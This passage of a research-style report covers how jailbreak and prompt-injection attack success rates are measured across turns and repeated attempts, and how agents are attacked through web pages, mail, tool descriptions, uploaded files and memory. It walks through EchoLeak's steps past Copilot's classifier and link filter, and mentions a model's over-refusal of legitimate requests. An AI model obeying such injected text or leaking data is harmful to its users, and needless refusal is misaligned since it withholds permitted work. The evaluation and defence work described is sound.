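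The red-teamers' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks on the three defences that the researchers could test fully. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of goals. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks.

These results showed that a near-zero success rate for automated attacks could hide serious weaknesses. They are weaker evidence that using several turns made the human attacks succeed, because the human attackers had other advantages over the automated attacks. They had professional experience and could change the model's randomness setting, and a second or third person sometimes tried again. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison. They report that 91.62% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but people who are free to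 use several turns will often do so whether or not they need them. They suggest limiting red-teamers to a single turn in future work, which would help to show how much the extra turns matter.

Cisco's 2025 tests replaced the people with an automated attacker and covered eight open-weight models.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
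| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

Chang and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones, although their own figures give ratios of 1.7 to 8.5. More importantly, the single-turn and multi-turn rates come from different tests. In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private database, with one try per prompt. The multi-turn test tried five strategies on each of 96 harmful goals, in conversations that averaged between five and ten turns. The tests therefore used different goals and prompts, and each multi-turn conversation gave the attacker several chances.

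We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from conversation. Chang and colleagues note that resending a single-turn prompt might produce more successes, and they leave repeated tries for later research. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, both wrote the multi-turn attacks and judged whether they had worked. Cisco also sells the testing product used to produce the figures, and the report recommends that companies buy such security products.

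The table can still help someone choose a model for a chatbot. Phi-4 looks safer than Gemma 3 1B in the single-turn column, but it fails more than twice as often in the multi-turn column. This difference matters even if its cause is unknown. Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's multi-turn rate is low because Google emphasizes safety. It may also be low because a model with only one billion parameters often failed to give answers useful enough to count as successful attacks.

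Young's ten-model study makes the safety explanation harder to accept, because attacks on a larger Gemma 3 model, with 12 billion parameters, succeeded for all 100 harmful requests taken from JailbreakBench, a public list. For six of the ten models, attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of the requests. The rates for the other four were lower: 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 55% for MiniMax M2, and 73% and 78% for OpenAI's two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B.

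Multi-turn success rates, like single-turn ones, depend on how a model is tested as well as on the model itself. The Cisco study and Young's had two models in common. Attacks on DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 79.65% of Cisco's conversations and on 99% of Young's goals. For GPT-OSS 20B, the figures were 39.66% and 78%. The studies used different goals and judges, but Young also used a much more capable attacking model and let it explore many conversations, sending GPT-OSS 20B an average of 80 queries per goal.

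The attacker's effort also varied within Young's study. Attacks succeeded on 97% of goals against Kimi K2 but on 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers. Extended reasoning may well explain part of this large difference. However, the search sent Kimi K2 Thinking only 28 queries per goal, compared with about 80 for each of the GPT-OSS models. Since unsuccessful searches should take longest, the search probably stopped sooner on Kimi K2 Thinking, perhaps because low scores led it to drop conversations early. A more persistent attacker might have succeeded on more than 42% of the goals.

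It is also somewhat uncertain which replies were harmful. The model that wrote the attacks also judged the replies, and a second judge agreed with it on only 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. When the two disagreed, the first judge was more often the one that called the reply harmful, so Young's rates may be somewhat too high.

### The multi-turn test of GPT-6 Astra

Most of the detailed figures come from open-weight models released in 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a current closed model, includes a multi-turn test run with the production safeguards switched off. The attackers could read Astra's replies and change strategy between turns. OpenAI did not use these attackers in Astra's training and says they were quite different from the ones it did use.

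This design avoids much of the unfairness in the static test, which reused attack prompts written for older models. Here the attackers could respond to Astra's replies. But their general strategies came from OpenAI's earlier red-teaming, so they may still have suited older models better.

OpenAI reports the result as a curve of Astra's pass rate against the number of attempts, $n$. Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts, so the pass rate cannot rise as $n$ grows. Repeated attempts also raised the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6.

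A curve like this is more informative than a single rate because a reader can choose the budget that matches a likely attacker. According to OpenAI, Astra did better than earlier models. The card graphs the curve but doesn't give its values in the text, and the description of the test omits the turn limit and the number of goals. The curve is good evidence of how OpenAI's models perform relative to one another against the same attackers, but it can't be compared with Cisco's or Young's percentages.

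The smaller GPT-6 Luna also improved, but OpenAI cautions that some of its higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A multi-turn test therefore needs harmless conversations of similar length and style, just as a catalogue needs harmless requests.

OpenAI also had adaptive attackers test Astra with its safeguards on. Four private red-teaming companies combined human experts with automated methods and, unlike ordinary users, could see which part of the safeguards had blocked a request. They found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although the automated searches mentioned earlier did find some. To meet those criteria, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help while leaving the model capable enough to provide it, so the companies' result doesn't mean that every reply was harmless. One part of OpenAI's automated red teaming used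 an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the target model.

### Whether the turns themselves cause the gain

Multi-turn tests usually produce higher success rates than single-turn tests. A conversation gives the attacker more tries and more information, and either could raise the success rate even if the model remembered nothing from earlier turns. Models may also lose track of their rules as a conversation develops, which is how Chang and colleagues interpret their results.

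Young's results suggest that long conversations often contributed little to the success of TEMPEST, a multi-turn attack. Against Mistral Large 3, TEMPEST reached all 100 goals using 115 queries, and each successful conversation consisted of a single message, so in this case it was effectively a source of good single-turn prompts. Across the six weakest models, the average number of turns ranged from 1.0 to 3.6. Young had no single-turn test for comparison and relied on rates from earlier publications instead.

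The high averages for the stronger models can't show that successful attacks needed many turns. Young reports 22.7 turns for MiniMax M2 and 17.2 for Kimi K2 Thinking as the average turns to a successful jailbreak. However, each conversation was limited to five turns, so the averages must combine turns from several conversations. They also match the total number of saved turns divided by all 100 goals, including those the attacker never reached. Because a search stops early when it succeeds, failed searches add more turns, and a high average partly reflects those failures.

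A more direct approach is to combine all the attacker's messages from a successful conversation into one prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did this with the 537 successful jailbreaks that Li and colleagues had collected, arranging the messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or computer code. They then tested these prompts on four models, including GPT-4o, and compared them with the original conversations.

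The single prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. They also used less than half as much text on average. Many of these attacks therefore worked even when the target received all the attacker's messages at once, without its own earlier replies.

These results don't show that conversation is useless to attackers. Ha and colleagues replayed conversations that people had originally adapted to a different model. If GPT-4o refused the second message, the third was still sent unchanged, whereas a live attacker would have adapted it. The researchers also define a combined score that takes the most harmful reply from the three formats, so any gain measured with it partly reflects having three tries instead of one.

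The red-teamers had also used live conversations to find the words that Ha and colleagues later combined. A conversation might be a good way to discover an attack even if a single message can deliver it afterwards. An attack that takes one person half an hour to find could then spread as a prompt that anyone can copy.

Multi-turn attacks showed a smaller gain in at least one comparison that kept more of the method the same. Young cites AutoAdv, an automated attack whose multi-turn version improved on its single-turn variants by 24%, far less than the multiples in Cisco's table. But Young also reports that in the original TEMPEST study, the attack had much higher success rates than earlier tree-search and refinement attacks while using fewer queries. If so, extra queries can't explain TEMPEST's advantage, although it may have started with better prompts.

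The evidence suggests that attackers who adapt over several turns often break systems that pass single-turn tests, so anyone running a chatbot should test for such attacks. It is unclear how much of the increase in successful attacks comes from the target's memory of the conversation, and this probably varies between models.

### A control with the same number of queries

To find out whether adapting over several turns helps an attacker, a tester needs a single-turn test with the same goals, attacker, target settings, judge and number of target queries per goal. If a conversation can contain eight messages to the target, the single-turn test should allow eight messages, each in a fresh chat, and count the goal as reached if any of them works.

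The comparison can go further by using two kinds of single-turn test. In the repetition test, the attacker writes eight prompts in advance and never sees a reply. In the revision test, the attacker reads each reply before writing the next prompt, but the target forgets everything between prompts. An invented example with 100 goals shows how the results separate the possible causes:

| Test | Attacker sees earlier replies | Target remembers earlier messages | Queries per goal | Goals reached |
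|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | No | No | 1 | 10 |
| Repetition | No | No | up to 8 | 25 |
| Revision | Yes | No | up to 8 | 34 |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | up to 8 | 40 |

If $R$ is the share of goals reached in each test, the total gain from one prompt to a full conversation splits into three parts:

$$R_{\text{conv}} - R_{\text{one}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{rep}} - R_{\text{one}})}_{\text{more tries: } 15} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{rev}} - R_{\text{rep}})}_{\text{feedback: } 9} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{conv}} - R_{\text{rev}})}_{\text{memory: } 6}$$

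The target's memory accounts for 6 of the 30 percentage points between the first and last rows, and a difference of six goals in 100 might be due to chance. Comparing only those two rows would wrongly suggest that conversation made the attacker four times as successful. If a tester can run only one control, revision is the better choice, because it differs from conversation only in what the target remembers.

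Both tests should have the same maximum number of queries and stop at the first success. Matching the average number of queries used would be a mistake, because that average depends on how often the attacker succeeds. Turns in abandoned conversations should count toward the maximum, just as abandoned prompts do. If the attacker explores six conversations of five turns each, the revision test should allow 30 prompts.

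A long conversation uses more computing power than the same number of separate prompts, because the target has to process the earlier messages again at each turn. An operator worried about how much attackers must spend may therefore also want to compare the tests at equal cost, in addition to equal numbers of queries.

A harmful answer may be spread over several replies, none of which is enough by itself, so the judge should read the whole conversation. For a fair comparison, the judge should also read the replies from the fresh chats together, since an attacker could combine those too.

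At the prices Young paid, the three eight-query tests in the example would cost under $200. Young spent about $2,400 on roughly 97,500 model calls, or around 2.5 cents per call. The three tests would need at most 2,400 queries to the target, or 7,200 calls if each query also needs one call to the attacker and one to the scorer. Leading closed models may cost more.

The results can help an operator choose a defence. If most of the gain in attack success comes from extra tries, limits on repeated requests should help. OpenAI, for instance, may restrict or suspend accounts after repeated attempts to get dangerous help, although an attacker could open new accounts. If the gain comes from the target's memory of earlier turns, a filter that reads the whole conversation, or a limit on conversation length, may work better.

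A deployed product may also link chats that look separate to the user. Some of OpenAI's tests included a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, and some chatbots carry memories from one chat to the next. Earlier chats may therefore still affect an attacker's results in a new one. The tester can use a new account for each prompt to isolate the effect of conversation, then repeat the test on one account to see the results in ordinary use.

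## Counting repeated attempts

Giving every attacker the same number of attempts makes a comparison fair, but the tester still has to choose that number. The obvious way to convert a success rate for one attempt into a rate for a hundred often gives a badly wrong answer.

### When every attempt has the same chance

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, and that one attempt's result has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two in a row both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The attacker needs only one success, so

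$$\text{success within } k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance per attempt | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

When the result is small, it is close to $k$ times $p$, so ten attempts at 0.1% give about 1%. It grows more slowly as it approaches 100%. On these assumptions, an attacker with 100 tries at each goal would still achieve nearly two thirds of their goals against a system that stops 99% of attempts.

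### Why the formula misleads

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a prompt-injection benchmark built by Gray Swan. The results appeared in a bar chart, and Willison (2025) wrote out the numbers in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With $p$ set to 4.7%, the formula predicts 38.2% at ten attempts and 99.2% at a hundred, which are too high by about 5 and 36 percentage points.

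For the other four models in the chart, attack success rates were also lower than the formula predicts at both budgets. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, succeeded 12.5% of the time with one attempt and 60.7% within ten, compared with the formula's 73.7% for ten attempts.

The most likely reason is that some goals are harder than others. The attacker achieves the easy ones within the first few attempts, and later attempts go to goals that are much less likely to succeed. The average chance of success per attempt among the remaining goals therefore drops as $k$ grows, while the formula holds it constant.

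An invented test with 100 goals shows the size of the effect. Ten goals are easy, with a 38% chance of success per attempt, and 90 are hard, with a 1% chance. The average is 4.7%, the same as for Opus 4.5. With ten attempts at each goal, an attacker would on average reach almost all of the easy goals but only about nine of the hard ones, or 18.5% of all goals.

| Goals | $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
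|---|---|---|---|
| All equal at 4.7% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| 10 at 38%, 90 at 1% | 4.7% | 18.5% | 67.1% |
| 60 at 7.8%, 40 at 0.08% | 4.7% | 33.7% | 63.1% |
| Opus 4.5, as published | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |

The invented third row comes within 0.1 points of all three published figures. In that row, most goals are moderately vulnerable and attacks on a large minority almost never succeed, unlike in a system that is secure except for a few weak points. Many other mixtures would fit three numbers equally well, so this is only a guess about Opus 4.5. Results for each goal would show whether the guess is right and which actions an operator should put behind a permission check.

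Unequal difficulty can only lower the curve relative to the equal-difficulty formula. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise it again, because each attempt is then more likely to succeed than the last.

### The beta-binomial model

Two groups are a crude description, since goals usually vary more smoothly. The standard way to represent this is to let each goal have its own success probability $p$, drawn from a beta distribution. Two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set its shape, and its average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The number of successes in a fixed number of attempts at each goal then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and

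$$\text{success within } k = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails after $j$ failures in a row. The factors rise towards 1 because every failure is evidence that the goal is hard. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=9.5$, the first attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance falls to 2.5% after ten failures and 0.5% after 90. At least one of 100 attempts succeeds for 70.9% of such goals, compared with 99.4% if all the goals were equally hard.

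In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the number of successes on each goal. This works better than calculating a success rate for each goal and treating it as exact, because the statistical model allows for the fact that a goal with no successes in 20 attempts may have a true rate of 2%.

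### New attacks or repeats of one

A hundred attempts could mean a hundred different attacks or one attack sent a hundred times. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 doesn't specify which applies to the ART figures. It describes a pool of attacks that had worked on several models and gives success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, but it doesn't explain how Gray Swan drew the attempts from that pool.

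*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the original benchmark paper by researchers from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that the ten attempts were different attacks. It describes 4,700 attacks on 44 target behaviours, or about 107 for each, and reports success per behaviour at 1, 10 and 100 queries. Willison also reads the ten attempts this way.

If so, and if the pool was still about that size, a hundred attempts would use up nearly all of it. The 37% of goals not achieved by then would be those for which the pool held almost no working attacks. An attacker with a new idea might still achieve them, so the curve could be flattening partly because the pool is limited.

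Elsewhere in the same card, "attempts" means tries at refining an attack. Anthropic gave Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, 200 such attempts against Opus 4.5 in coding environments. With standard thinking, the success rate rose from 0.7% after one attempt to 17.5% after 200. The formula would give about 75%, far above the rate reached even by an attacker that could revise its approach.

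Repeating an attack only helps if something varies between attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first sent each fixed prompt 100 times to a model set to choose its most likely words, so the 100 attempts amounted to one. When they noticed the problem, they raised the model's temperature, which controls randomness, and reran everything.

As a simple check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies per goal by the number of attempts. In their corrected tests, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio needs investigation but may be harmless, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same canned refusal each time.

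A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical replies from a commercial service. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

### At least one success or success every time

Researchers also use $k$ in a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if it works in all $k$ repeats. This success rate falls as $k$ grows. An attack with a 50% chance of success per attempt has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. Readers therefore can't interpret "ASR at $k=10$" without knowing which rule the tester applied.

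Counting at least one success makes sense when a single leak or unauthorised payment is enough to cause harm, while requiring success every time helps someone judge whether a jailbreak is dependable enough to pass on to others. OpenAI's pass-rate curve for GPT-6 Astra also falls as $k$ grows, but only because it shows 100% minus the attack success rate within $k$ attempts.

Monteuuis and colleagues apply the stricter rule in *The Great Pretender*, the study that includes the Claude test above. They ran four attacks (random rewordings, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) with five random seeds on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, served as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of one lowered an attack's success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

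The drop disappeared completely when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, and they attribute all of it to randomness in the judge. Under the ten-verdict rule, Crescendo's success rate was 32% at a judge temperature of 1.0 and 86% at zero. The study therefore doesn't support the conclusion that many jailbreaks work only occasionally.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe the single-verdict rate as inflated. They are probably partly right, because their attacks stop searching once the judge labels a reply harmful, so a chance false positive can end the search too early. But requiring ten unanimous verdicts can undercount successful attacks. If a judge correctly labels a harmful reply 95% of the time, that reply has only a 60% chance of passing ten times in a row. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the randomness without requiring unanimity, although the judge can still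 repeat the same error every time.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. One part of the paper refers to an evaluation set of ten prompts, where a single changed verdict moves the result by ten percentage points, while the intervals in an appendix are based on 1,000 prompts. The researchers tested no closed commercial models.

### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Running 10,000 attempts on every goal is expensive, so several groups have tried to predict the result from a smaller test. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that keeps sending random variations of a request until one works. It fitted a power law,

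$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a\,k^{-b},$$

to the results from 1,000 attempts and used it to predict success at 10,000. For text, the predictions missed the observed rates by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues showed why a curve like this might appear. If goals follow a beta distribution, the share still unreached shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$ when $k$ is large. A test with $n$ attempts per goal therefore gives a prediction for a larger budget $K$:

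$$1-\text{ASR}_K \approx (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 100 attempts reach 60% of goals and $\alpha$ is 0.3, increasing to 1,000 attempts cuts the share of goals not reached from 40% to about 20%.

Predictions based on 100 attempts differed from actual results at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 points, in a test that covered 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. A naive method that applied the simple formula to each request's observed success rate was off by 12.04 points, largely because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed.

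These are good results, but the systems were easy targets. In all 12 combinations, attacks eventually reached at least 72% of the goals. The tests do not show how well the method works when a hundred attempts reach only 2%, which is the case that matters most for residual attack success. So few successes provide little information for estimating $\alpha$.

Extrapolating from a few attempts can overestimate the success rate, as it does for Opus 4.5. A beta distribution that matches the published rates at one and ten attempts has $\alpha$ near 1.15 and predicts about 85% at a hundred, but the actual rate was 63.0%. This isn't a fair test of Feng and colleagues' method, which uses results for each goal and many more attempts. Still, no beta distribution fits all three points. One likely reason is that a beta distribution implies every goal will eventually be achieved, so it can't represent a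 large group of goals that the available attacks can't achieve.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve at very large budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that it depends on the hardest goals. If some goals have a success probability arbitrarily close to zero, the share of goals not yet reached falls slowly, as a power law. If every goal's success probability per attempt is above some fixed minimum, that share eventually falls much faster, exponentially. In their experiments, strong attacks on weaker models produced the exponential pattern. Their theory agrees with the measurements only qualitatively, and most of the models they tested were open and had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

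In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both patterns. He finds that the exponent of the supposed power law drifts as the budget grows, and suggests that the switch to exponential growth may come from using a finite list of prompts. This is plausible, because once only one prompt on a list has yet to succeed, the chance that it keeps failing must fall exponentially, even if a longer list would have behaved differently. Biroli fitted his own five-parameter model on up to 100 variations of each prompt and found that it predicted results at 10,000. He tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do.

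All of this work concerns attackers who make independent attempts. Biroli explicitly excludes adaptive methods such as PAIR. For random variations of a request, predicting results at up to ten times the tested budget seems reasonable if the system resembles those in the studies. For an adaptive attacker, or a system that has hardly ever failed, the tester should run the extra attempts or leave out the larger budget. Graphs should mark predicted points differently from measured ones.

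### Choosing the budget

The right $k$ depends on how many attempts an attacker could make. The competition behind the ART benchmark gives a rough idea of human effort. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts in a month, or around 900 each. With 44 scenarios, that is about 20 attempts per person per scenario. All contestants together made nearly 1,900 attempts on each scenario for each of the 22 models. A $k$ of 20 might therefore represent one motivated person, and a $k$ of 2,000 a crowd that shares what it learns. Automated attackers can make far more attempts than either.

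Rate limits and account bans reduce the number of attempts available to attackers who have to log in. Anthropic says it monitors Claude for malicious coding and acts against the accounts involved. If an operator suspends an account after 20 flagged attempts, and an attacker can plausibly open five accounts, then 100 attempts is a sensible limit to assume. Only attempts that the operator detects count towards a ban, so evaluators should base the limit on a test of the monitoring rather than on the written policy. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the model will also start with better attacks.

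These limits do little against indirect prompt injection, where the attacker may have no account. As Anthropic points out, one malicious instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it. Each visit repeats the same attack on a different user, so the useful figure is the expected number of victims, which is the number of visits times the success rate per visit. At a 0.2% success rate, 10,000 visits would produce about 20 compromised sessions. This calculation holds even if some visits are much riskier than others, provided the rate is an average over the visits that actually occur.

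### Publishing the whole curve

A tester should publish success at every budget up to the maximum, which needs no extra attempts. If a goal has $M$ recorded attempts, of which $s$ succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a success is exactly

$$1-\binom{M-s}{k}\bigg/\binom{M}{k}.$$

If two of 100 attempts succeed, for instance, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k=10$ attempts is 19.1%. Averaging this estimate over all goals gives one point on the curve. The calculation requires the tester to keep going after the first success, and it suits attempts whose order doesn't matter. For an adaptive attacker, the tester should instead record the attempt that first achieved each goal and plot the running total of goals achieved.

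Comparing attacks at only one number of attempts can give the wrong ranking. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

The ranking of two defences can also reverse when successes are counted per goal instead of per attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested two defences on the model Gemma 2 9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. The first, which had the model assess each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of attempts, and the second, a separate filter, stopped 95.6%. The first let through about 20 attempts and the second about 440, yet attackers reached 12 goals against the first and 10 against the second, because the filter's failures were concentrated on a few goals. The difference of two goals could easily be chance, but the first defence's far lower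 failure rate per attempt brought no visible benefit against a persistent attacker.

Anthropic's safeguards for computer use produced a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on standard thinking. They cut the attack success rate on a single attempt from 28.4% to 18.9%, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The 200-attempt figures would fit a test with 14 scenarios, in which case the rise comes from one scenario and is probably noise. Still, an operator who saw only the single-attempt figures would have expected much more protection.

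Developers differ in how many attempt counts they publish success rates for. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gives ART results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts and coding and computer-use results at 1 and 200, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score. The later Opus 5 results quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) go up to only 15 attempts, at which the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. Comparing that rate with one at 10 or 100 attempts requires guessing how the rate changes between those counts.

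## Why tools, retrieved documents and uploaded files leave attacks that succeed

Many of the attacks behind those attempt curves arrive in web pages, emails, files and tool output rather than through a chat window. Anyone who can email an agent that reads its inbox can try to attack it, whereas a chatbot that reads only its user's messages is exposed to just that user. The agent also tends to have access to something an attacker wants, such as a mailbox or a logged-in browser.

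### One sequence of text

Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise their unread messages. The software around the model handles the request roughly like this:

1. It joins the operator's system prompt, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text.
2. The model writes a call to the mail tool, and the software runs it.
3. The software adds the messages to the end of the text.
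4. The model reads the whole text again and predicts what comes next, which may be a summary or another tool call.

By step 4, a stranger's words are in the same sequence as the operator's and the user's. The model turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a list of numbers, and a given token starts with the same numbers whoever wrote it. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a document. But the labels are also input, and training only makes the correct ranking more likely. If a message contains text that looks enough like a legitimate instruction, carrying it out may be the model's most probable next step.

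Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix doesn't carry over because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and natural language has no such grammar. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that don't create a hard security boundary.

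Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a proof. Imagine an ideal observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{TV}).$$

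The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two groups of representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time.

Single tokens from the two sources are certain to overlap somewhat, because everyone uses words like "the" and "you". Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains in the later representations that drive the model's decisions. If they are right, no training can guarantee that a model of this kind will always separate the two sources. The theorem doesn't estimate how often attacks will work. The error could be tiny, but even a tiny error helps an attacker who can keep rewording a message until one version falls in the overlap.

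### Why a filter cannot just delete instructions

A filter that removed every instruction from outside content would stop agents from doing much of what people use them for. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the guide on the program's website, or to answer an email in which a colleague requests a file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, points out that agents often start with an incomplete request and have to pick up further instructions as they work. Tool descriptions and add-on "skills" consist largely of instructions.

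The filter would therefore have to determine whether this user would want this instruction followed. "Send the report to the address below" is routine in a message from the user's manager but may be an attack in one from a stranger. Blocking a list of suspicious phrases doesn't solve this, and David C warns against relying on such lists because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

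### The entry points

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What the user sees | What an injected instruction could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who can post a comment | The agent's clicks, if the user is watching | Any site where the browser is logged in |
| Mail, calendars and other connected accounts | Anyone who knows the address | An ordinary-looking message, or nothing if the agent gets to it first | The account's contents and its power to send |
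| Shared document stores | Anyone who can add a file or send a message that the store indexes | The answer, perhaps with a list of sources | Every document the user can open |
| Uploaded files | Whoever wrote the file, who may not be the person uploading it | The visible page | The rest of the conversation and any connected tools |
| Tool descriptions and results | The tool's developer, anyone who takes over the tool, and the authors of the data it returns | Usually just the tool's name | Whatever the agent's other tools can do |
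| Long-term memory | Anyone whose content the agent may take notes from | Often nothing at the time | Later conversations, including unrelated ones |

Browsers combine several of these. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the risks to Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that can click and type as the user would. In the company's demonstration, an attacker plants a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows its instructions and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

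A document store adds an obstacle for the attacker, because the system must first retrieve the malicious document. The attacker can improve the odds by covering many topics in one long message, so that some part of it matches whatever the user asks about. The user may never have opened the message and may not know it is in the store.

A user who uploads a file chooses what the model reads but may not see all of it. For example, a CV can contain a hidden line addressed to the recruiter's AI. Software that converts a file to text may also pass along metadata, such as a title or comment field, and a model that accepts images can read words in a picture that a person would overlook.

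Tool descriptions reach the model before it has read any outside data. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the descriptions of tools that agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. An attacker could do the same by publishing a tool that looks useful or taking over one that people already trust. The eight models tested, all from 2024 or 2025, usually carried out the hidden instruction. They also completed the user's request in 92% to nearly 100% of cases, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

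Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it arrived. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let a malicious page or document plant instructions in the app's stored memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

Stored notes can mislead an agent even when they are true. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave six models histories of past experiences to turn into memories. Keeping a different selection of genuine experiences, or processing the same ones in a different order, could lead an agent to make a worse decision later. A filter for false or malicious text would have nothing to remove. However, the researchers set up these conditions directly, so their results don't show how easily an outsider could create them.

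### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use it to steal company data by sending an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, list the safeguards that failed. In general terms, the attack went like this:

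1. The attacker sent an employee an email with no attachment or malware. Its instructions read as though they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a work question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. The email's text led the model to pick out sensitive information and put it inside a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but the filter missed some ways of writing them.
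4. The employee's software tried to load the address automatically, as it would a picture. A browser rule blocked unknown sites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list.
5. The information reached the attacker's server. The employee had clicked nothing, and the email had also instructed the model not to mention it as a source.

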